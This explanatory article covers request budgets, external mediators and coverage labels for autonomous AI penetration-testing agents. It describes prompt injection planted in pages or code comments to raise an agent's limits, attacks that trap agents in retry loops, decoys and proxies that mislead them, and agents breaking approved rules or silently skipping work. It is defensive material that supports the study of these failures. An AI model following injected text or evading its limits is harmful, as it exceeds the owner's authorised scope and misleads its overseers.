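# Request limits and human review for autonomous security-testing agents

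## How an autonomous security-testing agent works

An autonomous security-testing agent is an AI model connected to software tools that plans and carries out an authorised test of a computer system's defences, choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. Two of the simplest controls on a testing agent are a request budget and human review. A request budget limits the total number of messages the agent may send to the system under test. In human review, people check the weaknesses the agent reports. Both controls address the same problem, which is that the system's owner gives permission before the test begins, when nobody knows exactly what the agent will send.

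### Permission, scope and rules of engagement

Penetration testing is much older than the autonomous agents that now do it. In *CHECK penetration testing*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Without the owner's permission, such an attempt would be a crime.

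The scope of a test is the set of systems and actions that the owner has authorised. An online shop might include a test copy of its website but exclude the servers of the company that processes its card payments, because the shop has no right to authorise tests on them. The parties record the scope as part of the rules of engagement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* describes these as detailed guidelines and constraints, set before the test starts, that let the testers carry out the defined activities "without the need for additional permissions". This standing permission matters more when software does the testing. A human team can stop and telephone the owner when something looks odd, while an agent with the same permission may take dozens of actions a minute, according to Astra Security, a company that sells autonomous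 testing.

Written rules vary a good deal in detail. NIST (2008) drew attention to a template for them in a bulletin on its testing guide. The security vendor Secure.com, in *How to Set Rules of Engagement for a Red Team* (a red team is a group that imitates an attacker), lists five parts as the minimum: objectives, scope, authorised actions, communication protocols and legal sign-off. It adds that autonomous tests also need such a document, written for machine speed and constant testing instead of a two-week visit. The testing firm Praetorian, in its *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, allows its testers at most one attempt per account per hour when they try common passwords. Microsoft's *Rules of Engagement* require the owner to leave automatic blocking switched off and not to change the application until the test is over.

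### Scanners and agents

Software has helped with this work for decades, mostly in the form of vulnerability scanners. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes how a scanner sends known attack patterns, compares the system's responses with the signatures of known vulnerabilities, and reports the matches. This is fast, and because the list of checks is predetermined, the operator can know beforehand roughly what the tool will do. The same design also means that scanners often report vulnerabilities that do not exist, and that they miss weaknesses that appear only when several minor flaws combine, because no list can hold every combination. NIST recommended a penetration test for finding combined flaws.

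A testing agent uses a large language model in place of a human tester. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, describes the common design as a loop. The agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it, and reasons over the result to decide on the next step. Many scanners also branch, looking for open services first and then running only the checks that fit. But a developer wrote those branches before the test and a reviewer can read them, whereas an agent's model generates each branch during the test from the contents of the last response.

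DarkMoon, an open-source platform that Help Net Security described in *DarkMoon*, is one example. At the start of each run, the user states the scope as a set of targets, domains or address ranges. The platform finds the open services, identifies the software behind them, and starts specialised sub-agents to match. Results feed back into the loop, so finding a WordPress site can start a sub-agent for content-management systems, and later finding another kind of interface can start a different one. The sub-agents use more than fifty ordinary security programs in an isolated container, including complete scanners. The agent decides when to start a scanner but does not replace it, which matters a great deal for counting requests.

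### One loop on an invoice website

Suppose a small firm lets its customers read their invoices online and wants the site tested. It sets up a copy of the site with invented data and two test customers, A and B, with one invoice each. The agent has A's login. One pass through the loop could go as follows.

1. The agent requests A's invoice page. An ordinary page comes back, and its address ends in the number 1041.
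2. The model generates a guess: perhaps the site checks that a visitor has logged in, but does not check that the invoice belongs to that visitor.
3. Still logged in as A, the agent requests invoice 1042, which the firm created for B.
4. The model reads the response. A refusal counts against the guess. A page with B's invented name and amount counts in its favour.
5. If the page did appear, the agent stores the request, the response and the time as a candidate finding, meaning a weakness that it reports and that nobody has yet independently confirmed.

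The whole exchange took two requests and touched nothing but invented data. What the third request would be depends on step 4.

A candidate becomes a confirmed finding once an independent check or a person has reproduced it, because an apparent weakness may not be real. Some websites refuse a forbidden request in the text of the page but still return the status code 200, which nominally means success. A program that looked only at the code would report a weakness that doesn't exist. According to Help Net Security, DarkMoon labels findings that rest on such generic responses "Unconfirmed".

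### What a limit can count

An operator can limit a test by the number of requests, tool calls, turns or tokens it uses, by the money it spends, or by the hours it runs. A request is one message to the system under test, such as the HTTP call a browser makes to fetch a page. A tool call is one instruction from the model to a piece of software, such as a browser or a scanner. A turn is one round in which the model reads its context (the text it currently has to work from) and produces an action; some models can issue several tool calls in one turn. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write. Model providers charge for tokens, and in most tests of this kind that bill makes up most of the money spent.

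These units do not convert into one another at any fixed rate. Take three further turns on the invoice site, with invented figures and a price of ten dollars per million tokens:

| Turn | What happens | Tool calls | Requests | Tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A browser tool fetches one page | 1 | 1 | 4,000 | $0.04 | 5 seconds |
| 2 | A scanner tries 5,000 possible page addresses and returns a short summary | 1 | 5,000 | 2,000 | $0.02 | 10 minutes |
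| 3 | The model reads a long file already saved on the testing machine | 1 | 0 | 30,000 | $0.30 | 1 minute |

Every turn contains exactly one tool call, but the cheapest turn sends 5,000 requests, nearly all the traffic, while the most expensive sends none. DarkMoon's lead maintainer, Mehdi Boutayeb, told Help Net Security that a typical test of a web application costs about ten dollars in model charges. At the invented price above, ten dollars would pay for 500 turns like the second, or 2.5 million requests. A spending cap therefore protects the tester's budget but does little for the site's owner, who cares about what arrives at the site.

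A cap on hours would work better in this example, since 2.5 million requests would take the scanner about 83 hours. But that depends on the scanner's steady pace of 500 requests a minute, and another tool might run ten times as fast.

A rate limit caps the number of requests an agent can send per unit of time, but not the total. At 500 requests a minute, an agent can send 30,000 in an hour and 1.44 million over a weekend. A request budget caps the total, but without a rate limit, an agent with a fast enough tool could send all the requests in a budget of 5,000 within seconds. Praetorian's password rule sets only a rate limit for each account, so at a company with 2,000 accounts it would permit 48,000 attempts a day.

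It also matters where the limit is enforced. An operator can write "send no more than 1,000 requests" into the model's instructions, and the model may well comply, but it may also lose count or start a tool without any information about how many requests that tool will send. A hard limit is one that software enforces and the agent cannot change. For example, a counter outside the model can block every request after the 1,000th. DarkMoon has a similar control for tools. Boutayeb said that the model "never executes arbitrary commands directly", because a control layer admits only programs on an approved list. The list restricts which programs may run but does not by itself limit how many requests an approved scanner sends.

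### Present use and the OWASP standard

Use of these agents is growing, but the starting level is unclear. Nie and colleagues call adoption rapid, and Help Net Security places DarkMoon in a growing set of similar projects. A draft for a related standard on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that vendors increasingly market autonomous systems as able to perform or replace penetration tests, and that buyers cannot consistently tell verifiable claims from advertising. Astra Security would benefit commercially from reporting a boom, but it writes that security chiefs and purchasing teams are "not rushing to deploy" the technology. In *How to Evaluate Autonomous Penetration Testing Security Vendors in 2026* (2026), the company also complains of "agent-washing" in its own market. This evidence covers papers, products and marketing, not the number of tests on live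 systems, and the marketing may overstate actual use.

In April 2026 the OWASP Foundation, a nonprofit that works on software security, published the first version of its Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS), which Astra calls the first formal governance standard for autonomous penetration-testing products. The standard does not prescribe how to test. The overview in OWASP's *APTS* lists 173 requirements in eight domains: scope enforcement (26), safety controls (20), human oversight (19), graduated autonomy (28), auditability (20), manipulation resistance (23), supply chain trust (22) and reporting (15). The first requirement in the full list, given in OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), concerns the rules of engagement. In the same month a contributor with the username Hinotoi-agent (2026) added an optional template for those rules in three machine-readable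 formats.

APTS is voluntary. It has no certification body and no mandatory outside audit, and vendors may assess their own products. Astra itself advises buyers to ask for evidence because a bare claim of conformance "is indistinguishable from marketing claims". APTS is still at version 0.1.0, and OWASP classes it as an incubator project.

Jinson Varghese Behanan and Shikhil Sharma lead APTS, according to OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* project page. Astra Security says that it co-leads the standard, and the announcement in SecuritySenses' *A Discussion on OWASP Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS)* (2026) credits Astra's team with initiating it. Astra also sells a testing platform that it advertises as designed in alignment with APTS, so it has helped write a standard for its own product and its competitors' products. OWASP's *Governance* rules reduce this conflict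 somewhat, since leads serve as individuals regardless of employer and anyone may propose changes. But changes to the scope or the tiers need a majority of the leads, so both current leads must agree. These commercial ties don't make the requirements wrong, and anyone can judge each requirement because they are all public. But the ties are a reason to treat APTS as an informed draft from within the industry rather than a neutral verdict on what is safe.

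The standard grades products separately on assurance and autonomy. Its three tiers describe how much assurance a platform offers. Tier 1 has 72 requirements that cover the basics: the platform stays in scope, stops at once on command and leaves an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85 for tamper-proof records and findings that others can verify, and Tier 3 adds 16 for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous operation. The four autonomy levels, which Astra lists as L1 Assisted, L2 Supervised, L3 Semi-Autonomous and L4 Autonomous, describe how much the platform does without a person. The titles of the requirements in this domain range from "No Automated Chaining or Sequential Decision-Making" near the start of the list to "Multi-Target Campaign Management Without Intervention" further down. Even the small invoice loop goes beyond the ban on chaining, because the model chose to request invoice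 1042 based on what it had just read on the page for 1041.

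## Why the agent's steps cannot be approved in advance

A website's owner can read a testing agent's instructions and tool names before the test starts, but the agent writes most of its requests during the test. On the invoice site, even the second request depended on the response to the first.

### A tree of possible tests

The possible runs of an adaptive test form a tree. It starts with the first request and splits into one branch for each possible response, and each branch leads to the request the agent would send next. Suppose a test consists of six requests, and the site can respond to each in five ways that matter to the agent: the page it asked for, a refusal, a redirect to the login form, an error message, or nothing at all. The tree then contains 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 requests. At one minute per request, the owner would need about 65 hours to approve them all, although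 the agent would send only six.

If each request could get only five different responses, a test of 40 requests would have about 9 × 10²⁷ possible paths. Five is a low estimate, since real pages differ in many details and any of them might change what the agent does next.

A budget of six requests limits the length of all 15,625 paths, so the owner need not know which one the test will take. A scope rule also applies to every path if software checks each request before it is sent. The owner can approve limits like these in advance, but they provide less assurance than approving the steps would, because six requests within the scope could still include one that deletes a record.

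The size of the tree is only part of the difficulty. A branching scanner also has an enormous number of possible runs, but a reviewer can in effect review them all by reading its rules. An agent's corresponding rules lie in the numerical weights of a language model, which nobody can read the way a reviewer reads a program.

Rehearsing the run on a copy of the site, reading the log and approving a repeat also fails, because language models choose their output partly at random. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe two customers of their own testing platform, Inspectra, who each rescanned unchanged code with the same model version and got a different number of findings. If a run contains L random decisions, and each has a probability of at most k of coming out the same way twice, then two runs match throughout with a probability of at most kᴸ. For 50 decisions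 that each repeat 95% of the time, that is about 8%.

Operators can reduce the variation, most effectively by replacing some of the model's decisions with fixed rules. They can also merge duplicates and sort the findings, so that two quite different runs produce similar reports. This helps readers, but the site still receives different requests each time.

### Measuring adaptivity

Noumi and colleagues also propose a number for how far an agent's observations explain its actions. Let P be the sequence of actions in a run, and O the sequence of observations, meaning the responses and tool outputs that came back. Call the number A, because the paper's own symbol, α, also stands for an unrelated quantity in its cost calculations. The definition is:

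A = I(P;O) / H(P)

H(P) is the entropy of the actions, which measures in bits how uncertain they are before the run. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and four equally likely plans have two, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the plan that occurred. I(P;O) is the mutual information between actions and observations, the number of bits of uncertainty about the actions that disappear once someone knows the observations. A is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the observations remove, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

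Three hypothetical agents differ in what determines their steps. The first is a script that sends the same requests every time. The second has four equally likely plans, and the site's responses determine which one it follows. The third has the same four plans, but the responses only narrow them to two, and the model picks one of those at random.

| Agent | H(P) | Bits left once O is known | I(P;O) | A |
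|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully response-driven | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Partly response-driven | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For the script, the formula would divide zero by zero, so the paper sets A to 0 by definition.

One weakness of the formula is that mutual information is symmetric. An agent that chose pages at random and ignored every response could still score close to 1, because its requests could be inferred from the pages returned. The paper's method for estimating A from logs avoids this by comparing how much the plans vary across different targets with how much they vary across repeated runs on one target. If the plans have 5 bits of entropy across many targets and 2 bits when the target stays the same, differences between targets account for 3 of the 5 bits, and A is about 0.6. The agent that chose at random would score 0. The estimate needs many runs, or some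 grouping of similar actions, because two long runs are rarely identical.

An owner cannot tell from A alone whether advance approval is possible. The agent that chooses at random scores 0, yet nobody can predict its requests. A conventional scanner with branches scores close to 1 because its observations determine what it does, but a reviewer can read its rules. To approve the steps, an owner needs either a low H(P) or rules that a person can read, and a testing agent usually has neither. A is more useful for checking a vendor's claim that its product adapts to the target. The paper describes its quantitative claims as analytic, so they are derived and not measured on products.

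### How one misreading steers later requests

Suppose the invoice site refuses the request for invoice 1042 but still returns the status code for success. If the model mistakes the refusal page for B's invoice, the agent may request more invoices to find out how many are exposed. Those requests would make sense if the page were B's invoice, but here they are wasted. If the model instead mistook a real invoice for a refusal, the agent would drop a genuine weakness and use its requests elsewhere.

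Such mistakes matter even when they are infrequent. Suppose a run has 40 steps that each depend on the one before, and the model reads each response correctly with probability 0.98. It would read all 40 correctly in only about 45% of runs (0.98⁴⁰). To do so in 90% of runs, it would have to read each response correctly about 99.7% of the time.

The 0.98 is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that misreadings are independent and that the agent never corrects one. If a few confusing sites cause most of the misreadings, more than 45% of runs will be free of error, but the others will contain more errors. If the agent corrects half of its misreadings before it acts on them, the share of error-free runs rises to about 67%.

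An agent can also read a response correctly and lose it later. Noumi and colleagues traced one such failure in a scan whose final report contradicted its own evidence and described files the agent had never opened. The model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can work from at once, had filled up, and the earliest evidence had dropped out. In their worked example, the window holds 200,000 tokens and fixed instructions take up 12,000. If each phase of a test adds 28,000 tokens, the window overflows during the seventh phase.

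Replacing each phase's raw output with a 1,500-token summary would make room for about 125 phases. But summaries leave things out. If an agent repeatedly summarises its notes and keeps 85% of the important facts each time, it will have lost about half of the facts from the first batch by the fifth. The next request therefore depends on what the site returned and how much of that remains in the model's context.

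### When the target's responses mislead

*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of false evidence on agents. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, sat between the agent and a practice web shop with deliberate weaknesses. In half of the runs, the proxy altered certain responses after the shop had processed the request, so the weakness was still there and only the evidence that reached the agent changed. Each altered run was paired with a run that had the same model, prompt, tools and limits but true responses. The study covered five models and three weaknesses, with 15 pairs for each combination, for a total of 225 pairs, or 450 runs.

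The agent had to find different evidence for each of the three weaknesses. The first was SQL injection, in which a site executes part of a visitor's input as a database command. Whenever a probe of a kind the proxy recognised succeeded, the proxy made the result look like a failed login or an empty search. The second weakness let one customer read another's shopping basket, and the proxy disguised the result the first two times this happened. In the third, the token that a user receives at login contained a scrambled copy of the password, and the proxy removed that copy from the first token only. A run counted as a success if the agent obtained the real evidence, reported the weakness, and had a record that supported the report.

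| Weakness | Responses the proxy altered | Success with true responses | Success with altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | All recognised probes | 44.0% | 0% |
| Login token | The first | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Shopping basket | The first two | 45.3% | 40.0% |

The SQL injection runs failed for all five models, although the misleading responses made the agents more active. After the first altered response, the agents took a median of 14 more actions than in the partner runs and repeated themselves a median of 9 more times. In 19 of the 75 altered runs, the agent tried a different kind of probe, another part of the shop or an independent cross-check. None of these 19 runs recovered the evidence, although a route that the proxy did not disguise remained open. Chen and colleagues ran 18 more pairs with twice the time, but this did not help.

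The gap between the three weaknesses is harder to interpret because the proxy kept up the disguise throughout the SQL injection runs but dropped it after one or two responses in the other cases. The results may mainly show that agents recover when true evidence reappears. All the runs also used the same practice shop and allowed 40 tool calls, or 70 for the basket, and the paper acknowledges that higher limits might change the behaviour.

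An owner who has paid for a test has little reason to deceive the agent, but a defence on the site may still deceive it. *WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) describes a defence that places decoy links in real pages and leads automated visitors into a set of generated pages. The paper reports 216 runs of three scanners based on language models against 12 applications. On average, 93.0% of the distinct pages that a scanner requested were decoys. On one practice application, every scanner reached all the vulnerable pages without the defence and none of them with it. When the scanners were told about the decoys and instructed to stay on genuine pages, the average share of decoys was still between 85.6% and 94.8%, depending on the scanner and the model.

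Misleading links explain only part of this, because two of the scanners also try page addresses from a prepared dictionary and can reach decoys that way. The other scanner, YuraScanner, only follows links it finds. When Zeng and colleagues removed the simpler class of decoy links, the share of decoys among the pages it requested fell from 89.1% to 9.0%. YuraScanner's instructions were the same in both conditions, so an owner could have learned very little from them about where it would send its requests.

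### Old information in later stages

Responses can also mislead because they are out of date. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports that five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, systematically reviewed 111 studies. They divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to keeping access, and found that agents can handle individual stages but often lose track of passwords, sessions and network routes between them. Agents used expired information or recorded information under the wrong machine or account. They also took plausible output as proof that an action had worked, and passed their errors on to other tools and agents.

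Suppose an agent finds a password on a test server but records it under the billing server. Two stages later, it tries to log in to the billing server with that password. The owner had approved a sensible rule that the agent try a password only on the machine it belongs to. The agent broke this rule even though its own notes indicated that it was complying. Nobody could have foreseen this by reading the rule beforehand, because the error arose during the run. The review calls for independent checks on the effects of each action, partly because of mistakes like these.

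The review cites PentestEval, a benchmark that put the success rate for a complete test at 31%. The rate can be that low even when each stage usually succeeds, since seven independent stages that each succeed 85% of the time would all succeed only about 32% of the time. Much better results are possible, at least in a laboratory. According to Markovic, a research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best competing system reached them in 3. Greater reliability would still not let an owner approve the steps in advance, because even a perfect agent would choose its path based on responses that nobody had seen when the owner gave permission.

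### Do efficient agents need a limit?

A reasonable objection is that agents may send too few requests to need a limit. An agent that adapts can skip checks that make no sense for the site it is testing, so it should need fewer requests than a scanner. The invoice agent needed two, where a scanner might have sent thousands.

*AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) partly supports the premise that an agent's steps cannot be approved in advance. Its agent uses a language model to pick only the specialised tests that suit a site, and it adjusts each attempt to how the site filtered the last one. On a practice application, the agent needed 10 to 40 attempts to exploit a weakness with the best of three models, and roughly 20% and 40% more with the other two.

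That last figure, though, compares one agent with another rather than with a scanner, and it counts tokens, which are a poor measure of requests. AWE also solved only 54 of the challenges, against 80 for its competitor, so part of the saving came with narrower coverage. Zeng and colleagues also found that AWE is one of two scanners that try page addresses from a dictionary, which can produce many requests while using almost no tokens. Whether agents send more requests than scanners remains an open question, and the answer probably depends on which tools the agent starts.

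Even if agents usually send fewer requests than scanners, the site's owner needs protection from the runs in which they send far more. Suppose a scanner always sends 5,000 requests per run. An agent sends 300 in 99 runs out of 100, but in the remaining run it gets stuck and sends 500,000. The agent's average is about 5,300 requests per run, slightly more than the scanner's, and in its worst run it sends 100 times as many requests as the scanner.

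Runs sometimes get stuck. Noumi and colleagues describe a scan that normally finished within an hour but once took six because nobody had set a limit on one of its tools. Failing agents also seem unlikely to stop early. *VAST* (2026), which generates practice environments for testing agents, reports an early experiment in which 17 of 18 failed runs with a DeepSeek model and all 15 with a GLM model continued until they reached the maximum number of turns. Each would have ended sooner if the model had stopped calling tools.

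An attacker can also cause such loops on purpose. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how false error messages and oversized tool outputs can keep an agent retrying and replanning, sometimes while it still completes its task. The paper cites an attack that multiplied the cost of a single query by up to 658. This is the cost of running the model, but each retry directed at a website also sends at least one more request.

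Jaswal and Baghel themselves gave AWE ten minutes for each challenge and built spending controls into it. If an agent is economical, a limit barely restricts it. In the invented example, a cap of 5,000 requests would not affect 99 of the 100 runs and would stop the stuck one after 1% of its traffic.

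## Counting requests and stopping at the limit

A cap of 5,000 requests helps a website's owner only if something stops the 5,001st request. An operator can enforce the cap with a mediator, which is ordinary software that sits between the model and its tools and allows or refuses each action the model proposes.

### Limits written only in the prompt

Noumi and colleagues give three independent reasons why an instruction such as "do not spend more than one hour" can fail. One is the randomness in a model's output. An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but does not rule it out, and the chance of at least one violation grows over a long test. For example, if a model stays within the limit in 99.5% of the decisions where the limit matters, and those decisions are independent, it will stay within the limit in all of 100 decisions only about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰).

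The model can also miscount requests because it has lost context. The limit usually stays in its instructions, but the record of earlier requests may drop out of the context window. If an agent with a limit of 1,000 requests has sent 900 and the record of the first 600 is gone, the model can count only 300 and may conclude that 700 remain instead of 100.

The last reason is prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. Testing agents are especially exposed to this because their work is to read pages and files that other people control. A comment in a program's source code might contain a message to the agent, or a web page might contain a statement that the owner has raised the limit.

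Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, a blog post from a company that sells network security services, also argues that prompts help shape behaviour but do not enforce access. Something other than the prompt has to enforce the request limit, but including the limit in the prompt is still useful because an agent can plan better if its model has the number of requests remaining.

Operating systems have a similar problem, since a program that tries to open a file may be faulty or malicious. A small trusted component, called a reference monitor, therefore checks every attempt against the file's permissions and allows or refuses it. Noumi and colleagues cite a 1972 study for the US Air Force on this point and treat the language model as the untrusted program. In their formal model, a scope check outside the language model reduces the probability of an out-of-scope action to zero. This holds even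 if an attacker controls the language model completely, because the attacker can still only propose actions. If the scope appears only in a prompt, the probability is at least as high as the success rate of prompt injection.

That zero depends on the check identifying every target correctly. A scanner might start at an approved address and then follow a link to another server, so the tool's traffic needs checking as well as the proposal.

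OWASP's standard also places this kind of control outside the model. Its requirement APTS-SC-020, "Action Allowlist Enforcement External to the Model", is mandatory at Tier 1, the lowest tier. An allowlist names the permitted actions, as DarkMoon's list of approved programs does, but it does not limit how many requests those actions send. Two of the standard's requirement titles mention rate limiting, but no title mentions a limit on total requests.

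### One proposed action, step by step

Noumi and colleagues describe an algorithm for a mediator and report that their platform, Inspectra, has a working mediation layer with budgets. Their algorithm measures time, so a version that counts requests is an adaptation of theirs.

Suppose the owner of the invoice site allows 1,000 requests in total and at most 300 in any one tool call. The agent has made 120 requests when it proposes to run a scanner on 250 possible page addresses. The mediator could handle the proposal as follows.

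1. **Log the proposal.** The mediator records the tool, the target and the settings before it decides anything, so the log also includes the actions it refuses.
2. **Check the scope.** The test copy of the site is on the owner's list, so the proposal passes. The mediator also looks for a second, unapproved target hidden in the tool's settings.
3. **Check the remaining budget.** There are 880 requests left. If there were none, the mediator would refuse and give the exhausted budget as the reason.
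4. **Reserve the requests.** The mediator sets aside 300, the smaller of the cap for one call and the remaining balance. That leaves 580 for everything else.
5. **Run the tool with a cap.** The scanner's traffic passes through a counter that would block the 301st request. It tries all 250 addresses and repeats ten that timed out, so it sends 260.
6. **Record actual use.** The mediator adds 260 to the total and releases the other 40. The agent has now used 380 requests and has 620 left.
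7. **Return the result as data.** The mediator labels the scanner's output as material from the target and not as instructions. The model still reads the text, so this makes prompt injection harder but does not rule it out.

The original algorithm has no reservation step. It sets each tool's deadline to the shorter of the time allowed for one call and the time left in the session, then adds the elapsed time to the total when the tool finishes. This works when tools run one at a time, because no call can outlast the remaining time. It is also easier to build, since every computer has a clock, while counting requests requires a meter on the traffic.

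The mediator must confirm that the tool has stopped before releasing its unused requests. Otherwise, a scanner still running in the background could send 40 more requests after the mediator had allocated them to another tool. If a crash destroys the record of what a tool sent, the mediator should count the whole reservation as used. That could waste up to 300 requests, but counting fewer would risk exceeding the limit the owner agreed to.

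The total also has to survive a restart. If the mediator kept it only in memory, a restart would reset it to zero and give the agent another 1,000 requests. Inspectra runs each scan as a durable workflow, a type of program that saves its progress and can resume after a failure. A request counter would likewise need to save its total and resume from it after a failure.

If the mediator blocked requests without giving a reason, the model might treat the failed connections as evidence that the site was down. The algorithm therefore returns one refusal for an out-of-scope target and a different one for an exhausted budget.

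### What to count

A single tool call can send many requests even without a scanner. Suppose the agent opens an invoice page in a browser, and the site redirects the browser to a new address. That takes two requests. The page then loads 28 stylesheets, scripts and images, and one of the scripts checks for new messages every ten seconds. If the page stays open for five minutes, the script sends another 30 requests. The site has received 60 requests, but a log of tool calls would contain one entry.

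The redirect also needs its own scope check, because it might lead to the company that processes the shop's card payments. APTS requires a "Redirect Following Policy" at Tier 1.

Retries are easy to miss because the tool usually sends them without involving the model. A scanner that tries 500 addresses and allows three retries for each could send 2,000 requests. Retries also tend to increase when a site is struggling to respond, which is when its owner least wants extra traffic.

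Other security programs that an agent starts, such as the scanners inside DarkMoon, add their own retries, redirects and parallel connections. Some let users set a maximum number of requests, but that limit may not cover all of these. A counter that the traffic passes through works regardless of how each program makes its requests.

A reported request count may differ from the number of requests that reached the site. In *VAST*, the main test harness (the software that runs the agents) counts an accepted call as the number of requests it makes at once, with a minimum of one. It also counts one request for a call it rejects before the call reaches the target, and zero for a calculation on the testing machine. The paper therefore describes a request as an accounting unit. Its total of 5,755 requests across 16 failed runs includes rejected calls, so the practice servers may have received fewer.

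Counting rejected calls toward the budget prevents an agent from proposing invalid calls indefinitely, but if 30 calls from a budget of 100 are rejected, only 70 are left for the actual test. A count of calls can also be lower than the number of requests sent, because one accepted call may send two requests if the software behind it follows redirects automatically. An operator can avoid confusing the two by keeping separate totals for proposed calls and requests sent, and applying the owner's limit to requests sent.

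### Agents running in parallel

Suppose 990 of the 1,000 requests have been used and 20 agents are working at the same time. Each agent checks the balance, sees that 10 requests remain, and starts a tool that sends 10, which is within the limit at the time of the check. Together they send 200, so the site receives 1,190 requests in total.

If there is a delay between reading the balance and reducing it, several agents can reserve the same remaining requests. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which operation happens first. To prevent it, the mediator must check and reduce one shared balance in a single step that no other reservation can interrupt. Suppose 20 agents share a limit of 1,000 requests and 10 remain. If each agent asks for 10, one agent gets them all and the mediator refuses the other 19. If each asks for one, the mediator grants ten requests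 and refuses the rest. The total stops at 1,000 in both cases.

The same problem can arise with a single agent. *VAST*'s harness lets one call send several requests at once, and it ends a run for lack of budget only if no requests remain when the agent makes its next call. With only this check, an agent with one request left could make a call that sends 20 and go 19 over the limit.

The counter could also take requests from the shared balance one at a time, as they leave the testing machine. This would enforce the total exactly without reservations, but a tool might run out halfway through a check and produce nothing useful. A reservation gives the tool a known allowance before it starts, but other agents cannot use those requests in the meantime. If an agent reserves the last 300 and sends only 20, the others must wait for the remaining 280. Smaller reservations shorten the wait but interrupt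 tools more often.

All the agents have to share one counter, even if they run on different machines. If four machines each counted to 1,000 separately, the site could receive 4,000 requests.

### Ceilings for tools, agents and the whole test

Noumi and colleagues point out that a limit on each call does not cap the total number of requests in a test, because an agent can make any number of calls. Ten calls of 300 requests each would send 3,000. A limit on the whole test protects the site, but one stuck agent could use all of it before the others had begun. Operators therefore combine several limits, and the mediator grants no more requests than the smallest number left under any of them.

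Suppose an agent proposes a scan of 250 requests late in a test, and the operator has held back 50 of the 1,000 requests for cleanup:

| Ceiling | Limit | Used or reserved | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| This call | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| This tool, across the test | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| This agent | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Whole test, without the cleanup reserve | 950 | 860 | 90 |

The mediator can grant 90 requests. The agent may then shorten the scan or choose a smaller check.

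With 20 agents, the per-agent ceilings of 200 add up to 4,000 requests, so they cannot replace the ceiling of 1,000 on the whole test. The operator could instead give each agent 50 requests in advance. Separate counters would then be enough, because the shares add up to 1,000. But an agent with nothing left to test would keep its unused share, while another might have to stop in the middle of a promising check. A fixed division also fails if agents can start further agents and each new one receives 50 more requests.

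Inspectra applies the same principle to time. One call to its SQL injection tool may last up to 30 minutes, but all the tools in a session share a total of 60 minutes. The platform also caps turns, because a model can keep producing text without starting a tool, and a limit on tool use would not stop it.

### The reserve for cleanup and reporting

An agent that spends its entire budget on testing may be unable to write its report or clean up after itself. Noumi and colleagues recommend keeping 5% to 10% of the session budget for reporting, so that an agent that has used up the rest can still list what it did not cover. Their budget is measured in time, and writing a report takes time and tokens but sends no requests to the site. Cleaning up does send requests, because the agent may need to delete customer accounts it created, remove test files it uploaded or restore a setting it changed.

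Suppose it takes one request to delete a test account and another to confirm that the account is gone. A reserve of 50 requests covers 25 accounts, so if the agent has created 40, it will leave 15 behind. The mediator can prevent this by reserving the cleanup requests whenever the agent creates something. Each new account then uses three requests, one to create it and two to remove it. If only two unreserved requests remain, the mediator blocks the agent from creating another account.

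The mediator also has to keep the reserve for cleanup. Otherwise, the agent could use the last 50 requests to follow one more lead. Since the mediator's log lists what the agent created, it can restrict the reserve to requests that remove or restore those items. The reserve should include a margin because a failed deletion may require a few more requests. APTS makes "Evidence Preservation and Automated Cleanup" mandatory from Tier 2.

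### Labelling what the budget cut short

A test that stops at its limit has usually left something untested. If the report simply lists the weaknesses the agent found, readers may take the rest of the site to be sound. Noumi and colleagues attach the label "BOUNDED-BY-TIME" to every class of weakness whose tests ended early for lack of time. An equivalent report for the invoice site, with a request limit, might contain these entries:

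| Area | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other customers' invoices | All planned checks ran and found nothing | Tested, no weakness found |
| File uploads | The agent ran 40 of 150 planned checks | Cut short by the request limit |
| Password reset | The budget ran out before the agent began | Not tested |
| Card payments | The owner had excluded them | Out of scope |

None of the four areas has an entry in a list of findings, so they would all look the same there without the labels. The labels let the owner decide whether to pay for a further test of file uploads and password resets.

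Ordinary software should assign the labels from the mediator's log, because the model may no longer have the early parts of the test in its context. But the log alone may not be enough. Noumi and colleagues found that a sub-agent sometimes appeared to finish normally without writing its required file. Unless something checks for that file, the next stage skips a whole class of weaknesses, and the result looks clean. Their remedy is a short piece of code that detects the missing file and writes an empty record with an explanation.

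Automatic labels can also be misleading. In *VAST*, some runs ended on the first turn before the agent had sent any requests, but the software labeled them "missed_hidden_transition", the same label it gave to runs where the agent had explored an application and overlooked a step. The paper had to separate the two groups in its analysis. A request count beside each label would expose this mistake immediately.

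The record should also include the reason a run stopped. *VAST* distinguishes runs that the model ended from runs that reached a limit on turns or requests. But it puts a model's refusal to continue on safety grounds in the same category as a normal finish, so an area that the model declined to test could appear complete. APTS requires "Vulnerability Coverage Disclosure" at Tier 1.

### Routes around the counter

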